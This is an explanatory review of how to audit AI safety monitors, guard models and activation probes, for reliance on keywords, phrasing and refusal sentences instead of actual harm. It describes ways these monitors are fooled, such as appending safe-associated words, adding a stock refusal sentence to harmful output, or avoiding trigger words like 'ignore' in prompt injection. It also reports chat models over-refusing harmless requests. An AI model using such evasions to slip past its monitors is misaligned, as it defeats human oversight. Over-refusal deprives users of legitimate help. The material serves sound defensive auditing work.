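# Auditing what a learned safety monitor responds to

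## What a safety monitor is, and what it means for one to track risk

A safety monitor is a trained classifier that flags harmful requests to an AI system, or harmful responses and actions by it. Companies that offer large language models run monitors alongside them because determined users can often get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. A flag can block a request, interrupt an answer, or send the case to a slower check that uses more resources.

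People or other language models label thousands or millions of cases as harmful or harmless, and training adjusts the monitor until its outputs match the labels. Developers then measure its accuracy on a benchmark, a separate set of labelled cases. A high score shows that the monitor's verdicts agree with the labels on similar cases, but not what in the text produced those verdicts. Harmful requests tend to contain alarming words, and a monitor that has learned to detect those words may score about as well as one that has learned to detect harm. An audit tries to find out which of the two the monitor detects or, more often, how much its verdicts depend on each.

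### Guards and probes

A guard model is a separate language model or text classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Many guards have a fixed list of harms. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories, including violence, self-harm, copyright violation and, for inputs only, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). Qwen3Guard receives the category definitions and the conversation, and returns a severity level (safe, controversial or unsafe) and the category of harm. For responses, it also indicates whether the assistant refused.

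A policy-conditioned guard receives the operator's written policy along with the content it must judge. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the content in the user message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) offers several output formats, from a bare 0 or 1 to a record that lists the violated rules with a short rationale. The guide contrasts the model with "prebaked" guards such as Meta's Llama Guard, which have built-in definitions of unsafe content.

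Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) put the category list in Llama Guard's prompt, where an operator can edit it. During training they sometimes deleted the categories that a case violated and changed its label to "safe", so that the model would learn to judge only by the categories listed in the prompt. The line between the two kinds of guard is therefore blurry. A guard may also accept a new policy as input but give it little weight. An auditor can check for this by changing the rule while keeping the case the same.

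*Shieldstral* (2026) reduces policy-conditioned moderation to a single yes/no question. The model receives a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" together with the content, and computes a raw score for each answer, Y for yes and N for no. The safety score is then

s = exp(Y) / (exp(Y) + exp(N))

and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, built a guard for agents, meaning AI systems that act through software tools. It takes an ordered list of rules and a record of what the agent did, and returns an analysis plus the identifier of every rule that the record violates. The wording of a rule matters a great deal here. A rule against attempting an operation and a rule against completing it can give opposite verdicts on the same failed tool call.

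A monitoring probe takes a language model's activations as input, not text. Activations are the numbers that the model computes at each layer, for each token (a word or piece of a word), on the way to its output. For one token at one layer, these numbers form a long vector. The simplest probe is linear. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard version as a baseline, which multiplies each token's activation vector x by one learned weight vector w, then averages the results over the n tokens of the prompt.

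f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The probe then adds a constant and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and the system flags the prompt if that number exceeds a threshold. Probes are attractive because they reuse activations the monitored model has already computed, so they add very little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports computational savings of six orders of magnitude compared with language-model monitors of similar performance.

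Newer probes are more elaborate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters that carries a memory from token to token and produces a new harm score at each one. It detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test conversations, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text, at thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of benign conversations. Unlike a policy-conditioned guard, this kind of probe is never given a rule, so it learns any policy it follows from its training labels.

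### Probes as monitors and probes as instruments

The word "probe" also has an older use, and the literature often confuses the two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of work that flourished between 2016 and 2019, in which researchers fitted small classifiers to a network's activations to see whether they could extract information such as a sentence's length or its syntactic categories. They used these classifiers to measure what the activations contained and did not intend to deploy them.

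Suppose an auditor trains a small classifier on a guard model's activations, and it recovers with 95% accuracy whether a request names a human target. This classifier is a diagnostic probe, and its accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the guard's verdict may not depend on it. Barez and colleagues warn researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

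A monitoring probe and a diagnostic probe can be mathematically identical, each consisting of a weight vector and a threshold. Kramár and colleagues credit the linear probe to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, which Barez and colleagues list among the diagnostic studies. A monitoring probe that separates harmful from harmless cases is working as intended, because its score is the verdict. If a diagnostic probe separates them, however, the auditor has learned something about what another model contains but nothing yet about that model's decisions.

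A sparse autoencoder (SAE), another such instrument, is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary. For any given input, most of the weights are zero. Ideally, each direction, or SAE feature, matches one concept, so an auditor could look for a "weapons" feature and see which requests activate it. In practice the match is rough. Barez and colleagues list known problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, concepts split across several features, and dictionaries that differ between training runs.

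### Risk factors, surface cues and shortcuts

A risk factor is a property that makes a case harmful under the policy, such as an intent to injure someone or working instructions for a weapon. A surface cue is a word, phrase, format or source marker that accompanies a label without making the case harmful or harmless. A shortcut is a learned dependence on a surface cue. It works on data like the training data but fails when the cue no longer accompanies the label.

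*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard illustration, which comes from outside safety. A small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes were moved around, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Testing on the original arrangement could not have exposed this, because rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels all give the right answers there.

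People who build guards know about this problem and try to prevent it through their training data. The Qwen Team paired unsafe prompts with similarly structured safe ones, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not treat "make" as a sign of danger. The data generators for *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guard for AI agents, produced each risky example with a harmless one that shares its surface features. These precautions are sensible, but each pair protects only against the cue it holds constant. In the Qwen pair, the word "bomb" still predicts the label perfectly, so a guard could learn to treat any sentence containing "bomb" as unsafe, including a question about how bomb disposal works.

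What an audit must test, then, is a claim with two halves. A monitor tracks a risk factor if its verdict changes when the risk factor changes, and stays put when only the cue changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the second half a formal definition. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, and X(z) the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z with all else fixed. The monitor, written as a function f, counts as counterfactually invariant when swapping one value of Z for another never alters its output, that is, when

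f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′ (strictly, outside a set of inputs with probability zero). Tests that change one property of an input and watch the verdict are attempts to produce such pairs by hand.

A guard that never flags anything is invariant, so invariance alone doesn't show that a guard tracks risk. *XSTest* (2023), a test suite for exaggerated caution in language models, addresses the same problem. It has 250 safe prompts, many of which look dangerous, and a model that complied with every request would get a perfect score on them. The suite therefore also includes 200 unsafe prompts, made by minimal edits to the safe ones. For example, "kill a Python process" (stop a running program) became "kill a person".

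### An invented example

The XSTest pair is half of a larger design with four kinds of prompt. This example illustrates the design with a fictional guard and invented numbers. The risk factor is a request for help in killing someone, and the cue is the word "kill". The flag rate is the share of prompts of each kind that the guard flags, over many variants.

| Example prompt | Harm? | Cue? | Flag rate |
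|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a person?" | yes | yes | 0.95 |
| "How do I end a person's life?" | yes | no | 0.40 |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | no | yes | 0.60 |
| "How do I stop a Python process?" | no | no | 0.02 |

Suppose the benchmark contains only the top and bottom rows, so that harm and cue always coincide. The guard catches 95% of the harmful prompts and passes 98% of the harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is 96.5%, which would please most developers.

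Adding the cue word raises the flag rate more than adding harm does. The cue raises it by 0.55 among harmful prompts (from 0.40 to 0.95) and by 0.58 among harmless ones (from 0.02 to 0.60), an average of 0.565. Harm raises it by 0.35 when the cue is present and by 0.38 when it is absent, an average of 0.365. On a benchmark made only of the two middle rows, where every prompt has either the cue or the harm but not both, the monitor's balanced accuracy is 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

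The guard does respond to harm, with an effect of 0.365. Tracking is a matter of degree, so an audit that reported only "shortcut" or "no shortcut" would leave out most of the information in the table. A few exceptions in the benchmark would not have revealed the problem. If one in twenty of both the harmful and the harmless prompts broke the usual pattern, balanced accuracy would fall only from 96.5% to about 93.7%.

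Which rows a test covers also matters. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard, Arbiter, wrongly flagged only 4.80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and concludes that the guard is robust to harmful words in safe contexts. That figure is far better than the invented 0.60 in the third row, but it doesn't show how the guard handles the second row, where someone asks for the same harm in milder words.

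### What the usual scores measure

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that reducing either this rate or the share of harmful cases that get through tends to increase the other or reduce usefulness elsewhere. Raising the threshold for flagging a case, for example, reduces false positives but lets more harmful cases through.

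AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the monitor tends to score harmless cases higher. For a yes/no verdict, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so the fictional guard's AUROC is 0.965 on the easy benchmark and 0.40 on the hard one.

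A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the thresholds operators need. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions, a category that is broader than harm and includes, for instance, requests for medical advice. Their preferred probe design averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets. On the test datasets, with the threshold set to flag only 1% of low-stakes cases, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

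None of these numbers shows whether a guard responds to harm or to vocabulary. A word-count baseline, a simple classifier that uses only which words occur, can help. Examples are naive Bayes and a linear model on TF-IDF weights, which count words but discount those that are common everywhere. In the invented example, a baseline that checks only for "kill" scores 100% on the easy benchmark and beats the guard. When such a simple method does that well, a high score on the same data is weak evidence that a guard has learned anything more. The baseline's score does not prove that the guard relies on words, because the benchmark cannot distinguish a guard that does from one that doesn't.

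The same tool can clean the data beforehand. McKenzie and colleagues found that when they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, it relied too heavily on particular words. They changed how they generated the examples, then used a word-count classifier to discard those in which terms such as "minor" or "trivial" dominated the prediction.

### Who decides what counts as risk

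All of this assumes that someone has already decided which properties of a case matter. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) observes that researchers often invoke spurious correlations, features that are useful in training data but unreliable in general, without formally defining them. Veitch and colleagues define their terms but leave each analyst to judge whether a given dependence is spurious for the intended use. Geirhos and colleagues say the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

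Whoever writes a safety monitor's policy decides which properties of a text make it a violation and which are only surface cues, so the same property can be either. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard as "only as useful as the policy boundary it learns". On a children's games site that bans swearing, a swear word is itself the violation, and a guard that reacts to the word alone is working correctly. On a helpline for people in distress, the same word is a surface cue. The Shieldstral paper makes a similar point about content that suits a cybersecurity research tool but would be deeply harmful on a mental health support platform.

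A benchmark's labels also reflect a policy about what counts as unsafe, which its scores usually don't show. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats "controversial" cases as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. In strict mode, its largest version has an F1 score of 91.4 on the Aegis benchmark and 68.9 on ToxicChat. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught.) In loose mode, it scores 76.0 on Aegis and 82.8 on ToxicChat. Much of the apparent error on either benchmark is disagreement about which cases count as unsafe.

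An auditor therefore needs a written policy, or failing that a recorded human judgement, before running any test. Without one, the auditor could too easily decide afterwards that a surprising verdict was what the policy meant all along. Even with one, some cases will have no clear verdict. Alfano and colleagues had a language model label their training conversations by working through a fixed graph of policy questions, and they left a passage unlabelled where the possible answers led to different verdicts. An audit has no correct verdict to compare with the monitor's on such passages.

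## How guard models learn words and stock phrases in place of harm

Most guard models learn at least partly from text written by other language models. A developer asks a model to write harmful requests and then harmless ones, and the two sets tend to differ in ways other than harmfulness. Training rewards the guard for using any difference that predicts the label.

Researchers first met this failure in other fields. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues collected examples from across machine learning. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Other classifiers identified cows by the grass behind them and failed on cows at a beach. Larger datasets do not remove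 the problem, because cows stand on grass in those too. Geirhos and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training objective. A model that only has to tell classes apart can use any feature that does so, even one unrelated to what defines the class.

### How an association becomes a shortcut

WildGuard is a useful guard to study because its developers published its training data and described how they made it. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a narrow topic and asked it for requests that a language model should refuse. They also asked it for harmless requests that seem harmful, modelled on the prompts in XSTest, and gave it the example of a question about how to smash a ball in tennis.

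These harmless prompts may have introduced a new cue. All eight of the paper's representative examples are questions, whereas many of the harmful prompts are commands, such as one to write a blog post shaming a teenager. A guard trained on this mixture can get many cases right by checking whether the prompt is a question.

Training favours such a cue because it is easy to learn and, once learned, leaves little error to correct. Suppose the guard assigns probability p to the correct label. The usual loss is −log p, and the correction to the guard's score is proportional to 1 − p. If an easy cue raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, the correction becomes fifty times smaller, and further training does little to teach the guard what the request is for. Machine-learning researchers call the preference for easy features "simplicity bias" and the shrinking of the correction "gradient starvation".

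Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, observed a sequence of this kind in chat models they were training to refuse harmful requests. Over the first 40 or so training steps, the models came to depend on the formatting around a user's message. From then until about step 100, they refused more and more harmless requests, which Liu and colleagues attribute to sensitive words. After that, rewards were close to their maximum and the training signal fell sharply. These were chat models, not guards, and the gradient starvation explanation rests on intuition and a simplified mathematical model. But the arithmetic of the loss is the same for a guard, and for a monitoring probe trained on similar labels.

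A guard model that relies on a shortcut can flag harmless text that contains the cue and miss harmful text that doesn't. Both errors occur in defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system will read. Many such attacks tell the system to ignore its earlier instructions. *InjecGuard* (2024) reports that two widely used detectors, ProtectAIv2 and PromptGuard, flagged a harmless sentence because it contained the word "ignore". *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested for this error systematically by adding words typical of attacks to harmless inputs and counting the extra refusals. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes how an attack that avoids the familiar trigger words can get through because it superficially resembles the benign training examples.

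### Keyword bias

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, measured which words in a guard's training prompts give away the label. For each word w and label y, they calculated the local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

The first factor is how often the word and the label occur together. The second is a logarithm that is positive if seeing the word makes the label more likely. Multiplying the two favours words that are common as well as informative. In an invented example, half of the text is safe. A word that makes up 1% of the text, with 80% of its occurrences in safe prompts, scores 0.008 × log(1.6), or about 0.0038. A word that makes up 0.01% of the text and appears only in safe prompts scores about 0.00007, even though it predicts the label perfectly.

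In WildGuard's training data, the five top-scoring items for the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can", none of which has anything to do with safety.

Tasawong and colleagues then took the 100 top-scoring words for each label and ran two tests on WildGuard and on NemoGuard, a guard from NVIDIA. In one, they strung together randomly chosen words associated with the harmful label. These strings are meaningless, so a guard should pass them, but both guards generally flagged more of them as the number of words grew. Strings of random vocabulary words did not have the same effect.

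In the other test, they appended safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts from the ORBench benchmark. WildGuard missed 20 of the prompts and NemoGuard missed 135. The guards' scores on the unmodified benchmark suggest they would have missed roughly 5 and 40 without the added words, so the words changed about 2% of WildGuard's verdicts and 14% of NemoGuard's. Both guards are sensitive to vocabulary, but WildGuard still caught 97% of the harmful prompts, which it could hardly have done by only counting words.

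The same paper compares WildGuard's performance on six benchmarks with the words those benchmarks contain. The table gives the average share of safe-associated and harmful-associated words in each benchmark's *safe* prompts. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall (the share of harmful prompts caught) and the number of safe and harmful prompts in each benchmark.

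| Safe prompts from | Safe-associated words | Harmful-associated words | WildGuard's precision | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | – | – |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% | 1% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% | 6% |
| ORBench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% | – |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% | 31% |
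| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% | 45% |

Tasawong and colleagues conclude from the precision figures that WildGuard performs poorly on safe prompts whose words differ from those in its training data. Precision is an awkward measure of this because it also falls when a benchmark has a small share of harmful prompts. About 13% of ToxicChat prompts are harmful, so WildGuard's precision is lower there than on JailbreakBench, even though it wrongly flags a far smaller share of ToxicChat's safe prompts.

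The false-positive rates support the conclusion better than the precision figures do. In the five benchmarks where the false-positive rate can be calculated, it rises steadily as safe-associated words become rarer. ORBench doesn't fit the pattern, since it has the lowest precision but a mid-range share of safe-associated words. Tasawong and colleagues used only its hard safe prompts, so difficulty may explain the exception. Difficulty may also explain some of the pattern, because the benchmarks differ in much besides vocabulary.

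XSTest also provides evidence that WildGuard does more than match keywords. On average, 36.2% of the words in XSTest's harmful prompts are safe-associated and 13.5% are harmful-associated. By vocabulary, these prompts look even safer than the safe prompts in WildGuard's training data, yet WildGuard flagged 91.5% of them as harmful. Evidently it uses both words and something else, and how much it relies on each varies with the kind of prompt.

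### Subtracting the effect of words

If a guard relies too much on vocabulary, one could try to estimate the effect of vocabulary and remove it. Tasawong and colleagues did this to WildGuard with a method called counterfactual inference, which needs no retraining. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys the sentence but keeps the vocabulary, and ran the guard on the result. They then subtracted some of that output from the guard's output on the original prompt:

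f_CFI(X) = f(X) − α · λ · f(do(X))

Here f is the guard's score before conversion to a probability, and do(X) is the shuffled prompt. The weight λ depends on the proportion of label-associated words, and α sets how much of the estimated effect to remove.

With α = 1, correcting for harmful-associated words raised average precision over the six benchmarks from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%. The best F1 score at any setting was 80.8, compared with 79.6 for the unmodified guard.

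The gain is small because many of WildGuard's correct verdicts also depended on these words, and the method subtracts their effect without replacing it. The estimate of that effect is also crude. A shuffled request for help with a bomb still mentions a bomb, so the method discards some legitimate evidence along with the shortcut. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that minimising the influence of shortcuts is not enough and that training must also promote the features a guard is meant to use. They tested only guards that judge prompts.

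### Refusals as a sign of safety

A guard that judges responses can also learn to rely on whether the response is a refusal. Developers need examples of harmless and harmful answers to the same sort of dangerous request, and the easiest harmless answer to obtain is a refusal. Rao and colleagues sent each prompt to a range of language models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply, then used GPT-4 to label the results. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains that models with safety training rarely produce unsafe answers, so the Qwen Team took these from base models, which have had no such training. Either method can easily lead a guard to confuse refusing with being harmless.

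Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, measured how closely refusals coincide with the label "unharmful" in two training sets. One of them, WildGuardMix, was used to train WildGuard and has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". Of the compliant responses, 8,341 are labelled harmful and 2,294 unharmful. A guard that labelled every refusal unharmful and everything else harmful would be right on 89% of these responses without assessing harm.

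The other set, GR-Train, belongs to a family of guards called GuardReasoner. In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful", and the same crude rule would be right 93% of the time. In WildGuardMix, the guard is never penalised for treating labelled refusals as safe.

To find out whether guards had learned this association, Feng and colleagues ran a counterfactual test on nine of them. They added a stock refusal sentence to each of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest, leaving the harmful content and the user's prompt unchanged. They tried three versions of the sentence and counted a case as flipped if any version changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they did the same with three sentences without a refusal.

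| Guard | Source of training data | Flipped by refusal | Flipped by control | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% | 37.01 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% | 16.73 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% | 10.29 |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | undisclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% | 13.48 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | undisclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% | 2.12 |
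| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | undisclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% | 3.91 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | undisclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% | 2.13 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2.0 | 5.57% | 5.28% | 0.29 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2.0 | 4.93% | 3.55% | 1.38 |

The percentages are shares of all the harmful responses, including those the guard missed even without the refusal sentence, so they understate the effect. WildGuard-7B caught only 67.38% of the unmodified responses, so the refusal sentence undid more than half of its successful detections.

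The control column is needed because any added sentence can change the verdict on a borderline case. The controls had almost no effect on WildGuard-7B, so the effect there comes from the refusal. For the two guards trained on Aegis2.0 data, a refusal had little more effect than an irrelevant sentence. The difference was also small for the larger LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard models, at about two points.

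Smaller models tended to be more vulnerable. Feng and colleagues compared the small and large versions in three families. Averaged over all their test conditions, the small version's flip rate was higher by 6.27 points for GuardReasoner, 7.46 for LlamaGuard3 and 7.00 for Qwen3Guard. There were exceptions in individual conditions, such as one on the Aegis2.0 test set where LlamaGuard3-1B did better than the larger version.

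### Does the training data explain the flips?

The proposed explanation is that guards treat refusals as safe because refusals are labeled safe in their training data. The ordering in the table fits this fairly well. Guards trained on the two audited datasets have high flip rates, and the Aegis2.0 guards have the lowest. But the table compares nine finished products that differ in many ways, and several facts weaken it as evidence.

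The two audited datasets are largely the same data. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86,759 of the 127,544 examples in its training set (68%) come from WildGuard's training set. The three guards in this group therefore provide closer to one independent observation of the effect of training data than to three.

The guards also started from different models and learned in different ways. WildGuard is a fine-tuned Mistral model that gives its verdicts directly. GuardReasoner starts from Llama models, writes out its reasoning first, and had a second round of training on cases it sometimes got wrong. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) trained the guards in *Aegis2.0* by adjusting only a small number of added parameters. The smaller Nemotron guard learned from reasoning data, and *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trains guards on reasoning traces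 from the large model DeepSeek-R1. Any of these differences could affect how strongly a guard reacts to a stray sentence.

WildGuard's output format suggests another explanation for why an added refusal sentence can change its harm verdict. The model answers three questions in order: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. It has already written the second answer when it writes the third, and in training a "yes" to the second went with a "no" to the third. The added sentence might therefore change the refusal answer, which then determines the harm answer. Feng and colleagues' figures suggest that this may be only part of the explanation. When a refusal sentence flipped WildGuard-7B's harm verdict, it also flipped the refusal verdict 61.6% of the time. In the remaining cases, only the harm verdict changed.

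The audit is limited because it counts labels, not sentences. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether a response was harmful only "if the Assistant's response does not refuse the request". They told human annotators to count a response that refuses and then answers anyway as compliance. The category of harmful refusals is therefore empty partly because of the labelling rules. Some of the 8,341 harmful responses could contain a refusal sentence, but the audit doesn't show how many do. The high flip rate suggests that there were too few for WildGuard to learn to ignore such sentences.

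Aegis2.0 is harder to reconcile with the simple explanation that a perfect association between refusal and safety is enough to create the shortcut. Ghosh and colleagues added 5,200 synthetic refusals and redirections to the dataset, all labeled "safe". If that explanation were right, guards trained on it should have the shortcut too.

LlamaGuard3-1B flipped more often than GuardReasoner-8B, but its training data is undisclosed, so nobody outside Meta can check whether it contains the same imbalance. The two sizes of GuardReasoner learned from the same data, yet their flip rates differed by almost six points, so the data alone does not determine the rate.

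On balance, the experiment shows that several guards treat a refusal sentence as evidence of safety even when the harmful content is still present. The training data very likely contributes, given how well the refusal rule works in the audited sets, but how much is unknown because Feng and colleagues did not retrain a guard on altered data. A cleaner test could use the six different base models that Rao and colleagues trained on WildGuard's data, which all scored within about two points of each other at detecting harmful prompts. Running the refusal test on those six would show how much the flip rate varies when the data stays the same.

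### Broader safe examples as a remedy

Feng and colleagues attribute the low flip rates of the Aegis2.0 guards to the variety of safe examples in their training data. Ghosh and colleagues started with responses from an early Mistral model that often complied with harmful requests, which left them short of refusals. They used a second model, Gemma-2-27B, to fill the gap with several strategies. Some of its responses refuse outright, while others offer different help, explain the possible consequences, give educational information or steer the conversation towards something safer. A stock refusal sentence therefore separates fewer of the safe responses from harmful ones, which should push a guard to rely more on the rest of the text.

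This is plausible but untested. Ghosh and colleagues trained versions of their guard with and without the 5,200 added examples, but compared them only on ordinary benchmarks. On WildGuardTest, F1 for harmful responses was 0.757 with the examples and 0.771 without them. On XSTest, it was 0.883 with them and 0.847 without. These differences are too small and inconsistent to indicate whether the added data changed how the guard reacts to refusals. Running Feng and colleagues' test on the same two versions would measure this directly.

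A more targeted remedy is to add the missing responses to the training data, those that contain a refusal but then give harmful help anyway, and label them "harmful". Every such example would penalise a guard for treating the refusal as a sign of safety. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu and colleagues applied the same principle to chat models that refuse too much. They masked the words of harmful requests one at a time to find which ones most influenced refusal, then had GPT-4o write harmless requests containing the same words. Together with a second change that reduced dependence on formatting, this cut unnecessary refusals by over 58%. In guards that were already trained, Feng and colleagues reduced the effect by switching off a small set of internal components.

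Data that weakens one shortcut may leave others in place. NemoGuard, which missed 135 harmful prompts after Tasawong and colleagues appended safe-associated words, was also trained on Aegis2.0. The varied refusals in that dataset may have made guards less responsive to refusal sentences in responses, but NemoGuard was still considerably more sensitive than WildGuard to ordinary words in prompts.

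## Whether monitoring probes detect harmful intent or vocabulary

A monitoring probe seems better placed than a guard model to avoid these shortcuts. Its input is the internal activations of a large language model, which has already combined the words of the prompt into something closer to their meaning. If the model distinguishes killing a person from killing a Python process, its activations should reflect the difference. Whether the probe detects that difference depends on the examples developers use to fit it.

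### How developers fit a probe

*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses the usual method for training a linear probe. The developer picks a layer, records the activation vector x for each labelled example, and rescales every coordinate to a common range. The developer then chooses the weight vector u and the constant that make the labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights, and leaves the language model unchanged.

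The vector u has thousands of entries, and the training set may have only a few hundred examples. With 200 examples and 4,096 entries, a linear probe can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the training examples therefore doesn't show that the probe has learned a real distinction, so developers report accuracy on held-out examples.

Researchers have treated probes' high scores on held-out data as evidence about what models represent. *Agent Safety From Within* reports that a linear probe can separate safe from unsafe records of agents' actions, and presents this as support for the view that safety follows the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models often encode a concept as a direction in activation space. But activations also encode which words occurred and whether the prompt was a question, so a direction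 that separates two datasets could correspond to safety, vocabulary or question form.

### Keeping the sentence and removing the harm

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated which patterns probes learn. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using harmful prompts from some public datasets and harmless prompts from others. The probes were typically about 99% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets.

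They first compared the probes with a naive Bayes classifier that uses only words and short phrases. It performed about as well as the probes, but this doesn't show whether the probes use the same information.

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the dangerous terms in harmful prompts with harmless ones that look or sound similar, such as "book" for "bomb", while keeping the grammar and the number of words. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these now harmless prompts as harmful, so they were responding to something other than dangerous content.

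To test whether the sentence form was responsible, the researchers used a language model to paraphrase the cleaned prompts, changing the phrasing but keeping the meaning harmless. Accuracy recovered. For the Gemma model, it rose from 23–30% on the cleaned prompts to 82.7% for the standard probe and 90.2% for a small neural network. The probes had evidently learned to recognise a way of phrasing instructions that the original harmful prompts shared. Paraphrasing changes many things at once, though, so the experiment doesn't isolate which aspect of the phrasing mattered.

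Finally, Wang and colleagues tested the probes on XSTest prompts that are safe but sound alarming, and the probes flagged 40–80% of them. They conclude that probes learn both instructional phrasing and trigger words.

A shortcut can also make a probe miss harm. When Wang and colleagues trained probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from BeaverTails, then tested them on AdvBench, accuracy fell to between 23% and 46%, whichever layer they used. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so every error was a missed harmful request. The probes may have learned to treat commands as harmless, because the Alpaca prompts are mostly commands and the BeaverTails prompts are mostly questions. AdvBench also consists mostly of commands, so a probe that had learned this would tend to label its requests harmless.

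Wang withdrew *False Sense of Security* in November 2025 because of "identified errors in the experimental procedure", without specifying them, and posted a new version in December. The paper was published in a conference volume in July 2026. Given the withdrawal, its main claim deserves checking against experiments by other people.

### A ranking that reverses

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that removing the most predictive words from the prompts lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models.

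This result is far below chance. The probe scored the harmless prompt higher than the harmful one in more than nine out of ten comparisons, so reversing its scores would give an AUROC above 0.90. The altered prompts must still differ in some systematic way that shifts the probe's scores, but in the wrong direction.

Overlapping cues are one possible cause. Suppose a probe adds 3 points for an alarming word and subtracts 1 for technical detail. A fitted weight can be negative even for a feature that is more common in harmful prompts, if it offsets another weight. If harmful prompts have both features and harmless prompts have neither, they score 2 and 0, and the ranking is perfect. Deleting the alarming words lowers the harmful prompts to −1 and leaves the harmless ones at 0, so every harmless prompt now ranks above every harmful one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even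 a tiny difference would produce the same reversal if it were consistent.

Another possibility is that harmful prompts lose more words to deletion than harmless ones and end up as short fragments, which a probe might score lower for reasons unrelated to intent. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen words from each prompt would test this.

Removing words can also make a prompt's original label wrong. "How do I build a bomb?" without "bomb" is no longer clearly a request for anything dangerous. The words that best predict harm are often the words that state it, so a probe that lowers its score when they are removed may be responding correctly. The collapse is good evidence that the probes depend on those words, but weaker evidence that the dependence is a shortcut.

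### Prompts on the same topic

A fairer test uses pairs of requests that share a topic but differ in what the user wants done. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built 450 such pairs with the help of language models and reviewed each by hand. A typical pair contrasts deploying malware with analysing it during an authorised investigation. The main collection, Twin-70, has 70 pairs.

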